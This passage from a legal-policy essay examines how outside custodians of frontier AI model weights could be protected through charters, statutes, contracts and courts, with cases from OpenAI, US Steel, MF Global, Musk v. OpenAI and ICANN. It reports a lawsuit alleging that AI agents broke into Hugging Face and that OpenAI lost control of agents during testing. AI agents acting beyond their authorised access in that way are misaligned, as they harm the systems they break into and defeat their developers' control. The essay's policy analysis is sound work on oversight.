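The fuller public text is the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the nonprofit on 27 October. Under it, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from the Foundation's 26 percent stake in the company. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still choose the board.

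Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this matters little, because the Foundation can fill the empty seats with people it likes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics who had campaigned against the original plan, warns that investors could use the power against whichever directors take the mission most seriously.

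The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not profit. Stokel-Walker reports that if the committee doesn't step in, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

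The memorandum does not mention model weights. The committee might be able to require outside custody anyway, because it oversees security practices in model development and can demand "mitigation measures". This is probably the easiest legal route to custody at OpenAI, since it needs no new statute or stockholder vote. But the committee could drop the requirement just as easily. Its exact powers depend partly on a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Its power to stop a release would not prevent an executive from running an unreleased model inside the company.

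The committee has little independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives its papers. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find one more director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. So most of the people who decide whether the Foundation dismisses the company's directors are company directors themselves.

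Not For Private Gain notes that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would chiefly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. A special share meant to restrain leaders can entrench them if their colleagues hold it.

The memorandum also does little to protect the committee's members. It does not stop the Foundation's board from replacing Kolter with a more agreeable director, as long as the new chair stays off the company's board, and it does not expressly require the Foundation to warn California first. Delaware does receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but it is unclear whether that includes a new chair. The memorandum has no clause requiring OpenAI to staff and fund the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* reads it as imposing that requirement.

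The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. OpenAI lists Adam D'Angelo as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he held a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, and that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. His stake may not have influenced anyone, but someone outside the company should decide whether custodians are independent.

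### Notice, enforcement and change

| What OpenAI might do | Who must approve it | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Change the company's mission | The Foundation | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Weaken the Class N rights | The Foundation | 21 days before the Foundation consents, if the change is material |
| Sell material assets | The Foundation | None, unless control of the company changes |
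| Change the safety committee's authority | The Foundation | In advance, with no fixed period |
| Amend the contract behind the committee's approval right | The Foundation and the company | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| Give up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Not listed by name |
| Copy or move model weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The notice rules are well drafted. The 21 days do not start until the attorney general has every material fact, and a notice that arrives after five o'clock counts from the next business day. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter. A custody agreement could borrow these terms and provide that no custodian's dismissal takes effect until 21 days after a complete notice. That delay would have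 prevented the Friday replacement and Saturday copy described earlier.

Notice gives the attorney general time to respond but no power to veto. An attorney general who objects has to go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach.

OpenAI's leaders cannot cancel the memorandum on their own, because termination needs the written consent of both parties. They would also have to deal with Delaware's separate conditions. But the Foundation's main powers last only while it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up that stock. If it did, the memorandum would still be in force but would have little left to protect. The board would owe a duty to the mission when it decided, and giving up the stock would arguably be a change of control that requires 21 days' notice.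 Still, a custody agreement should not let the guardian give up its powers without outside approval.

OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Fried told Gioino that "it wouldn't surprise me" if the company did so if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. According to the memorandum's opening paragraphs, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California, and the company promises to keep its headquarters there. It could offer or withhold these benefits when asking for a change. Both attorneys general are elected, and one who refused might later have to explain why the company had left.

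The first serious test of California's oversight was a lawsuit brought outside the memorandum. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the July attack, in which hundreds of AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and answered the subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, regular meetings did not give the attorney general's office a clear view of what was happening inside OpenAI.

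California is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's alleged cybersecurity failures, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count more violations than that, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. But a penalty on that scale would not deter someone who wanted sole control of a frontier model.

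### What AI statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers employees, but a chief executive can usually authorise a transfer, so the requirement does not address leaders who want to undo outside custody. The law does not require anyone outside the company to hold a key.

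A developer could write outside custody into its SB 53 framework, and breaking that promise could then cost it up to $1 million per violation. But the company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Leaders could therefore delete the custody promise, copy the weights the next day and tell the public a month later. A small amendment requiring notice *before* a change to weight security would make the statute much more useful for protecting outside custody.

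SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and report them, but this does not protect a university or trust company that holds a key share, because it is not an employee. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. It requires faster incident reports and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it has no custody requirement either.

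The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can order it to withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice adds specific measures, such as encrypted storage and checks against insiders, but the company operates these itself.

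European law may give a custodian some protection against losing its contract. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations, and that directive treats the early cancellation of a supplier's contract as a possible form of retaliation. It can also protect the firm that a whistleblower works for. A custodian might therefore have a claim if the company ended its contract after the custodian's staff reported a violation, but not if the custodian had only refused to release a key share.

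In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

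These powers deal with testing and release, and none of them would by itself give an outsider a key. A requirement to approve releases would not stop an executive from using an unreleased model privately. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators come closest to custodians, since they would presumably answer to the government and the company could not dismiss them. They might notice an unusual copy of the weights, but they would also need a share of the key or control over the machines to prevent one.

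Any custody statute would have to define what it covers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating companies instead of individual models, partly because developers change their weights almost weekly and new training methods have already outpaced some legal thresholds. This approach would suit custody well, because a duty placed on the company would cover each new model. A list of covered models would need constant updating, and the company's leaders would have an incentive to let it fall out of date.

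### Owners who may not control their companies

Defence contracting already uses a much stronger arrangement. An American company cannot do classified work while a foreign owner is free to control it, so the owner may have to give up its votes. Under a *proxy agreement*, the owner keeps its stock but hands the voting rights to American citizens who have security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or the owner. Under a *voting trust*, trustees who meet the same requirements take legal title to the stock. The Pentagon's security agency must approve the proxy holders or trustees. The owner still collects the profits and keeps a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the company or putting it into bankruptcy.

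Owners cannot dismiss proxy holders merely for being difficult, because the standard terms limit the grounds for removal and give the government a role in the decision. If an owner interferes anyway, the government can quickly suspend the company's clearance without going to a judge, and the company may then lose the contracts that made it worth buying.

A proxy agreement for an AI developer would move the founders' votes to approved outsiders, which most founders would strongly resist. A narrower version would leave the founders their votes and apply the same approval and removal rules to custodians of the weights. The government could make that a condition of classified AI work, but the condition would not bind a developer willing to do without such work.

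The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It often lets a deal proceed under a *national security agreement*, which may require security officers, outside monitors or directors whom the government has approved. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

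A less famous penalty from the same announcement is more relevant here. The committee fined an unnamed company $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, whom an agreement with the government had required. The removal left the post of security director vacant and the company's government security committee defunct. The case shows that such an agreement can make removing guardians a violation in itself, but the removal still worked, at least for a time. A fine of that size might not deter shareholders who wanted a copy of some model weights.

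The maximum penalty for breaking such an agreement can equal the value of the transaction, which would be harder to ignore. But CFIUS has authority only where a foreign investor is involved, so it does not cover an American founder who ends custody at an American company.

### The government's share in US Steel

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" and a national security agreement. US Steel's charter requires the president's consent for actions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring production abroad or closing certain plants. The golden share gives the White House the same kind of veto that the charter section describes for a custodian.

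In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company the president would use the share to prevent this. US Steel reversed its decision without a lawsuit.

Such easy influence also makes the share a worrying model for AI. The charter names Donald Trump as the person who exercises the rights while he is president, and gives them to government departments afterwards. It sets no test he must apply before consenting or refusing. A president with such a veto over weights could approve a dangerous transfer as a favour, or refuse a harmless one because the company's chief executive had criticised him. If a public official holds a veto over weights, the charter should state the permitted reasons for using it and require the official to publish each decision.

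### Client money and MF Global

Finance has long separated the people who make decisions about an asset from the people who hold it. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule generally requires an investment adviser with custody of clients' money or securities to keep them with a *qualified custodian*, usually a bank or broker. The custodian sends statements to the clients, and in many cases an independent accountant makes a surprise inspection each year. The SEC tightened the rule in 2009, after Bernard Madoff's own firm had held, or claimed to hold, his clients' investments.

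The licensed custodian and the unannounced inspection are the parts of the rule that are useful for weights, but the rule does not protect custodians from being replaced. Clients or their advisers can move an account to another bank, and an adviser can use an affiliated custodian if it accepts extra checks. This makes sense for a client's own money, because the client wants to be able to leave, whereas weight custody protects people who are not clients of anyone involved.

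The collapse of the futures broker MF Global in October 2011 shows how rules that keep assets separate can fail when a firm is under pressure. Federal rules required the firm to keep customers' money apart from its own, but as it ran short of cash in its last week, it used that money to meet its own obligations. On 28 October it took $200 million from a customer account and sent $175 million of it to cover an overdraft in London. Its bank, JPMorgan, asked for written assurance that such transfers were proper but never received it. When the firm failed three days later, about $1.6 billion of customers' money was missing.

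The accounts had the right labels, but the bank that held them followed the firm's instructions. A custodian of weights would offer no more protection if it released a share whenever an authorised officer of the company asked. It should release a share only after someone outside the company has given the written assurance.

MF Global's customers eventually got their money back. Its chief executive, Jon Corzine, agreed in 2017 to pay a $5 million penalty, more than five years after the collapse. Money is replaceable, so a slow remedy still had some value. A court-appointed trustee can't recover a secret copy of a model in the same way, because nobody can be sure that every copy has been found.

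### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can move much faster than this when they already have the power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Export-control law allows the department to tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first making a general rule or going to court. Congress has exempted most such decisions from the usual forms of judicial review.

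For custodians, this is the most encouraging evidence about timing. Within hours of hearing that a company had dismissed a custodian, an agency with similar authority over weights could order the company to freeze all transfers. Banks, cloud providers and the company's own engineers would then have to break federal law to help the chief executive, and many would refuse. The order would have to name the weights, though, because withdrawing a product from customers, as the government did with two models in June, leaves the weights with the company that made it.

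The episode also shows how little the public may learn about such decisions. An executive order that month described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. By October, an article in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system and listed many open questions about it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release details of its testing framework, according to the news site The Information. The department can lift a restriction as quickly and privately as it imposed this one.

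### Officials who waive or misuse their powers

A public authority that enforces custody can usually also excuse a company from it. The leaders may then find it easier to lobby one official than to persuade three custodians. They can promise jobs, threaten to move, or argue that a foreign competitor is about to overtake them. An official who agrees may face no personal consequences, especially if the waiver is secret.

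The more serious danger is that the official wants the model. Davidson and colleagues worry that heads of state, as well as company executives, could use AI to seize power. Suppose a government agency held one of the three outside key shares in the running example. The company already holds two, so the chief executive and one official could unlock the weights without the university or the trust company knowing. An official therefore should not hold a share when three shares are enough to unlock the weights. It would be safer if the official could block or delay the dismissal of custodians but could not help unlock the weights.

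Dividing the power between governments also helps. OpenAI would have to satisfy both Delaware and California to escape all its commitments, and a custody law could similarly require a state official and a federal regulator to approve any waiver. The law could also require every waiver to be made public 30 days before taking effect. These rules would sometimes delay a sensible change, such as replacing a custodian whose systems had been hacked. The law would therefore need a way to suspend a custodian at once while leaving the share locked.

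Ball would avoid a central regulator for reasons of practicality and political economy. In his proposal, the government authorises and oversees several private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers that choose to join gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Adapting this to custody would create a small market of licensed custodians. No politician would hold a key, and a custodian that released a share improperly could lose its licence.

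Developers would prefer the most obliging custodian. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a custody law could add a ban on changing custodians while a request for access is pending. The small size of the market is harder to fix. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a custodian might depend on one of them for most of its income, whereas an ordinary bank can afford to lose one client who wants it to break the rules.

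## Who can take the company's leaders to court

A court will consider a broken custody promise only if someone with standing brings a case. The company usually has the best claim. If the chief executive in the running example tells an engineer to keep a readable copy of the weights, the company can sue the chief executive for disloyalty, and it has the documents, witnesses and money to do it. But the board decides whether to sue, and its directors may owe their seats to the chief executive.

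Anyone else must either have a claim of their own or persuade a court to let them use the company's. They must also find out about the breach, pay for lawyers and still hold their position when the case begins. Suppose the company has a custody article in its charter and has prepaid the custodians' legal costs. Rough answers for each possible plaintiff would then look like this:

| Plaintiff | Would they learn of the breach? | Could they pay? | Could the leaders remove them first? |
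|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian with a contract | Probably, from alerts and inspections | Yes, from the prepaid account | Only by alleging a cause |
| Dismissed custodian | They know of the dismissal, but little of what follows | Only if the funding outlasts the dismissal | The leaders already have |
| Third-party beneficiary | Only if someone tells them | Rarely | Yes, if the signatories can amend the contract |
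| Dissenting director | Yes, if the matter reaches the board | Mostly from their own pocket | Yes, if the founders have the votes |
| Stockholder suing for the company | Late, from the press or filings | Often, if lawyers will wait for their fee | Yes, through a cash merger |
| Holders who meet the section 367 minimum | Late, but large investors may hear sooner | Usually | Yes, through a cash merger |
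| Trust's named enforcer | From the trustee's reports | Yes, if the trust has an endowment | Depends on the trust document |
| Attorney general | From a complaint or a subpoena | Yes | No, though they can lobby |
| Employee | Often before anyone else | Rarely | Yes, by firing them |

### Custodians and the people a contract names

A custodian that signed the agreement has to show that the contract is valid, that the company broke it and, usually, that the breach did some harm. Harm is hard to prove because a custodian such as a university loses no money when somebody copies a model. Federal judges require a concrete injury, and they disagree about whether a broken promise counts as one. State courts set their own rules. The agreement should therefore send disputes to a state court or an arbitrator, and give each custodian something of its own to lose, such as a right to inspect the machines.

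A dismissed custodian can sue over its dismissal, but may no longer be able to sue over the weights. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk and a former board member, Shivon Zilis, relied on a California statute that lets members of a nonprofit sue over self-dealing by its directors. Their claim failed because they were no longer members, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Leaders who dismissed the university could similarly argue that it lost its right to sue over the weights when it stopped being custodian. To prevent this, the contract can let a dismissed custodian keep its right to sue and its legal funding until an arbitrator upholds the dismissal.

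People who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it as *third-party beneficiaries*. Delaware courts ask whether the signatories meant to benefit the person suing and whether that benefit was a material part of the deal. Weight custody is meant to benefit the whole public, and judges are reluctant to let every member of the public sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county enforce agreements in which drug makers had promised the federal government to limit their prices. The county's clinics bought drugs at those prices, but Congress had left enforcement to the federal government. A court would probably also refuse to let a member of the public enforce California's memorandum with OpenAI.

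A custody agreement could name one or two outside bodies, such as a consumer group, and state that they may sue. It must also protect that right from amendment, because the signatories can normally change a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has accepted or relied on them.

### Directors and stockholders

A dissenting director may learn of a plan to end custody weeks before any outsider does. Delaware lets directors inspect the company's records for purposes connected with their role, but it does not let them, as directors, sue in the company's name. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to create that right, partly because stockholders could already bring the case. A director who owns stock can sue as a stockholder.

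Founders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without cause, unless the holders of a separate class of stock elected that director, in which case only those holders can. If the custodians hold special shares, the charter could let them elect one director, who could then warn them without fear of the founders.

A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf brings a *derivative suit*. The plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the wrong and must keep it throughout the case. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile. Since a 2021 case about Facebook, Delaware judges have decided futility by asking whether each director gained personally from the wrong, probably faces liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or probably faces liability. Asking is futile if at least half the directors meet any of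 these conditions.

If an independent trust chose a majority of the board, such as four of seven directors, a stockholder would probably have to let those directors decide whether the company should sue. Independent directors are more likely to sue a chief executive who has copied the weights, but having them on the board also makes it harder for stockholders to sue on the company's behalf when the board does nothing.

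Stockholders would also have trouble getting evidence. They can demand company records, but a 2025 amendment to section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute limits most requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which are unlikely to mention a chief executive's secret copy of the weights. The leaders can also end a derivative suit by merging the company and paying its stockholders in cash. Under *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), people who lose their shares in a merger generally lose the right to continue the suit, unless the merger was a fraud meant only to end the suit.

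A custody article gives stockholders a simpler claim. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract with the stockholders, so the holder of a single share can often sue directly over a violation, without asking the board first. A custodian with one share could do the same.

### The ownership minimum in section 367

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Those people cannot sue over the balance, because directors owe them no duty under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter. Only stockholders can sue, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2 percent of the shares on the day they file or, at a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million if that is less.

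A public listing greatly enlarges the group of people who could bring such a case against a company's board. At a private company worth $300 billion, plaintiffs would need 2 percent of the stock, worth about $6 billion if all shares had the same value. Once the company is listed, they need only $2 million of stock, which a small pension fund or a few long-serving employees could hold.

They would have trouble winning it. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that voted to end custody after a presentation on the costs of custody and how fast a competitor was moving would probably meet that standard. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

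The chapter is more useful for the information it makes companies disclose. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit. Its charter can require the report to be annual and public, and can also require outside certification. A company with a custody arrangement could have an outsider certify each year who holds the key shares.

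### Enforcers, attorneys general and employees

The named enforcer of a purpose trust normally sues the trustee. If the trustee hands over a key share, the enforcer can ask a court to replace the trustee and order the share back. But if the chief executive steals the share, the claim belongs to the trustee, and the enforcer can usually pursue it only when the trustee wrongly refuses to. The trust document should therefore let the enforcer sue the company directly. The company may also be an enforcer, as Anthropic is of its own trust, but it is unlikely to use this right against itself.

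An attorney general can issue subpoenas, has salaried lawyers and can't be fired by the company's leaders. But the office may have no authority over the dispute. It supervises charities and enforces statutes such as SB 53, whereas a contract between a business and a university can ordinarily be enforced only by the two parties.

California's attorney general can also let a private person sue as a *relator*, which in effect gives that person the state's standing. Musk and Zilis asked for this status to pursue their self-dealing claim. By March 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not replied. They had also tried to make him a plaintiff and, when he did not respond, had listed him as a defendant. His office declined to join the lawsuit in April, and in October he signed his own agreement with OpenAI.

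Employees rarely have a claim over the weights unless they own stock, but an engineer who makes an unauthorised copy knows about it before any custodian does. Whistleblower laws may help that information reach someone who can sue. SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention custodians. An engineer who told the custodian could therefore be fired and sued for breach of confidence. The company could remove much of that risk by promising in the custody agreement not to punish such reports and by adding an exception to its employees' confidentiality terms.

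### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI was the fullest test of whether a founder can enforce an AI company's mission, but it ended without resolving the question. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $44 million and left its board in 2018. When he sued in 2024, he was running a competitor, xAI. His amended complaint in federal court made 26 claims. The central one was that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, had taken his money for a charity and then built a business to enrich themselves.

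Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company or transferring material assets, such as intellectual property, until the case ended. Such an order could well have covered model weights, but she refused it on 4 March 2025. No document set conditions on Musk's gifts, so he relied on emails. In one from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it made a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. Gonzalez Rogers called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

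Musk did better on standing. Under the traditional rule, a person who gives money to a charitable trust can't sue to enforce it, because that is the attorney general's job. Gonzalez Rogers followed what she described as a modern trend and accepted him as a settlor, at least for that motion. OpenAI later argued that he had no standing because he had given $38 million through an intermediary. She rejected this argument in January 2026, reasoning that accepting it would make a great many charitable trusts harder to enforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. One trial judge's rulings don't bind other courts, but they would help someone who had paid to set up a charitable custody trust that the company later undid.

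Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of Musk's claims in May 2025 but let the fraud claims continue, as Courthouse News reported. OpenAI failed to end four remaining claims before trial, and two of them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to the jury. Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

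After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). They answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk had argued that the time limit should run from when he discovered the alleged misconduct, but no juror accepted his later date (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

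Few plaintiffs will ever have more money than Musk, who had complained about OpenAI's direction since 2017, but he had no signed document and did not sue promptly. Custodians would have a signed document, and in Delaware a written contract involving at least $100,000 can allow up to 20 years to sue. Delay could still hurt their case, since a judge may doubt that a matter is urgent if the plaintiff has waited a year to act.

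Musk's position as a competitor also gave OpenAI's lawyers arguments to use against him. In February 2025 he led a bid of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which Gonzalez Rogers said undermined his claim of irreparable harm. OpenAI also argued that his attempts to hire its staff for a rival business left him with "unclean hands", a defence the jurors never reached, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Rival developers may be among the few private parties able to afford a long case against a frontier company, but any that sued would face questions about its motives.

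### ICANN and the committees that could not sue

Some guardians can't sue because the law doesn't recognise them as legal persons. ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's domain names. In March 2014 the US government announced plans to give up its oversight of that work, and the people who took part in ICANN wanted another way to hold its board to account. They worked through committees and "supporting organisations" that represented groups such as domain registries, governments and individual users. These bodies already helped choose directors, but they lacked the legal personality they would need to enforce new powers against the board.

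Lawyers advising the reformers wrote, in a document ICANN published, that an accountability mechanism is binding only if somebody can ultimately enforce it in court. They also acknowledged that ICANN's existing arrangements had worked for years without much outside enforcement, and asked how important binding powers were to the community.

ICANN's *Empowered SO/AC Membership & Designator Models for Community Empowerment* (2015) compared two ways to provide those powers. A *member* of a California nonprofit has rights much like a stockholder's, including the right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf in some cases. A *designator* can appoint and remove directors but has few other rights under the statute. Under both models, the committees could take part informally but would need legal personality to enforce anything. Membership would also let the community approve or reject some of the board's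 decisions, according to meeting notes on ICANN's website. The reformers' second draft, in August 2015, proposed a single member that would act for the whole community.

ICANN's board objected to the member model and, that October, to the designator model. In a letter reproduced by Domain Mondo, the board called the attempt to limit a new legal body's powers "unproven territory". On 18 October the committee for individual users withdrew its support for membership. The reformers' lawyers had also told them that a sole designator would have "fairly robust" powers, though less enforceable ones than a sole member would have (ICANN). In their third draft, on 30 November, the reformers switched to a sole designator (ICANNWiki). This compromise let the community go to court without giving it all the statutory rights of a member.

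ICANN adopted that model in 2016. The new designator, the Empowered Community, is an association under California law that acts through five of the existing groups. It appoints and can remove directors, and the bylaws give it rights to inspect records and demand investigations. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* calls these powers substantial but indirect, because the directors owe their duties to ICANN, not to whoever nominated them.

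In the running example, the university, the trust company and the audit firm can all sue in their own names. A "safety council" of five professors could not sue as a council until it had a legal form. It would also need its own lawyers, because the AI company's lawyers would work for the company. eco's *ICANN accountability group drops member model* quotes a participant who similarly accused ICANN's legal department of protecting the corporation from the community. The power to dismiss directors would not be enough, because replacing the board may settle a budget dispute but does not bring back a copied model. The council should therefore also have the right to enforce the custody terms directly.

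## What a court can order

A custodian with the right to sue still has to ask for an order that would protect the weights. A custody dispute at a Delaware company would usually go to the Court of Chancery, which has no jury and can award money as well as order people to act or to stop acting.

Suppose the chief executive in the running example has dismissed the university on an invented charge and appointed a friendly replacement. The replacement holds the university's key share but hasn't used it. The university and the other two custodians go to court. If somebody used the share before then, the three custodians would need different orders, which are harder to get.

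### Why money is a poor remedy

Damages for a broken contract give the injured party roughly what it would have had if everyone had kept to it. The university would have received its fees, so it could claim little more than those. If somebody later used a copied model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would be harmed, but the university could not collect money for them. Stockholders may have no loss to claim either, because the company could well earn more without custody.

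Courts usually award damages after a trial, so damages mainly deter executives who expect to still be subject to the same courts by then. Someone who used a model to take over a state, which Davidson and colleagues fear could happen, would have little reason to worry about a judgment from its courts.

The agreement could instead fix a large payment in advance. Delaware judges enforce such *liquidated damages* if the loss is hard to calculate and the sum is a reasonable forecast of it. They don't enforce penalties, and a $5 billion payment to a university that lost its annual fee looks much like a penalty. But agreeing on a fixed sum does not necessarily prevent the custodians from obtaining other remedies. In 2019 the Court of Chancery issued an emergency order to enforce a non-compete agreement that had a liquidated damages clause, according to *Irreparable harm*, a page of posts on a Delaware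 litigation blog.

### Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are for a few days. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out the usual test in *Chirag Mody v. Steven Aldrich* (2025). The applicant must have a "colorable" claim, meaning one that isn't frivolous, and must show that it probably faces imminent and irreparable harm. It must also show that it would suffer more without the order than the defendants would under it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware is stricter and requires likely success on the merits even at this stage.

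In the example, the order would bar the company, the chief executive and the replacement custodian from using or handing over any key share, and from decrypting or copying the weights. If approved hardware could keep serving customers during the freeze, the order would do the company little harm.

The custodians would rather get this order before the chief executive hears of it, because a warning might prompt the copying. The Delaware Court of Chancery's amended rules (2026), in force since June, set the current conditions. Sworn facts must clearly show that the harm will happen before the other side can be heard, and the applicant must justify any failure to give notice. The order expires after at most 10 days, though the judge can extend it by up to 30 more. The company can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice to the custodians.

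Judges are usually reluctant to issue an order after hearing only one side. *Chancery Applies Preliminary Injunction Standard to a Motion for a TRO* (2011) notes that applicants in the Delaware Court of Chancery customarily warn the other side even when they want an emergency order. In 2011, a company called Smart Home asked that court to freeze, without notice, money that it said Brian Selway had wrongly withdrawn from its account. The court refused, according to Fox Rothschild's *Irreparable harm*. Custodians could argue that a copied file, unlike money moved through banks, may leave no trail. They would also need evidence of an actual threat, such as an automatic alert that somebody had tried to combine three key shares.

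### Preliminary injunctions

A preliminary injunction lasts until trial, and a judge can issue it only after notice to the other side. The applicant must show a reasonable probability of winning, a threat of irreparable harm and a balance of hardships in its favour. Laster (2021) explained in *P.C. Connection, Inc. v. Synygy Ltd* that a strong showing on one point can make up for a weak one on another, but an applicant who fails completely on any of them loses. In the federal case *Johnson & Johnson v. Samsung Bioepis Co. Ltd*, Krause (2026) observed that courts rarely grant injunctions before judgment, and even more rarely in contract cases.

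A recent Delaware case about a consent right should worry custodians. Lenders had advanced $82 million to Hecate Holdings, an energy company. Hecate had an option to sell its main asset to the Spanish group Repsol, and had promised not to change the option without the lenders' consent. It cancelled the option anyway in a settlement with Repsol, and directed Repsol's $75 million payment to a subsidiary instead of the lenders' account. Hecate didn't dispute the breach. McCormick (2026), in *NEC Fund VI HE Lender, LLC v. Hecate Holdings LLC*, still refused to order the money into the lenders' account, partly because it was unclear whether their agreement covered the money and because another creditor also claimed it.

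So the custodians must prove more than a lack of consent. Their agreement should state what happens if weights are decrypted without consent. For example, it could require the company to lock or destroy those weights, along with every copy and every model derived from them.

The Hecate ruling also depended on the difference between an order to stop and an order to act. A Delaware judge can issue an order to act only after a trial or on undisputed facts. "Do not use the key share" is an order to stop, but "Find and delete the copies" is an order to act, and the company would surely dispute whether any copies existed. Custodians who go to court after copies may have been made therefore have a worse problem and must also meet a higher standard of proof.

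Applicants must also post security, which pays the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A developer might say that a delayed launch would cost it $50 million a day. In the *P.C. Connection* case, a software supplier claimed that an injunction could cost it $7 million but offered no evidence, and Laster required no security beyond the $926,924 the supplier already held from its customer. Judges can set a nominal amount, but a large bond can shut out a plaintiff who can't afford it (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The company should agree in the custody contract that a nominal bond is enough.

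### Conceding irreparable harm in advance

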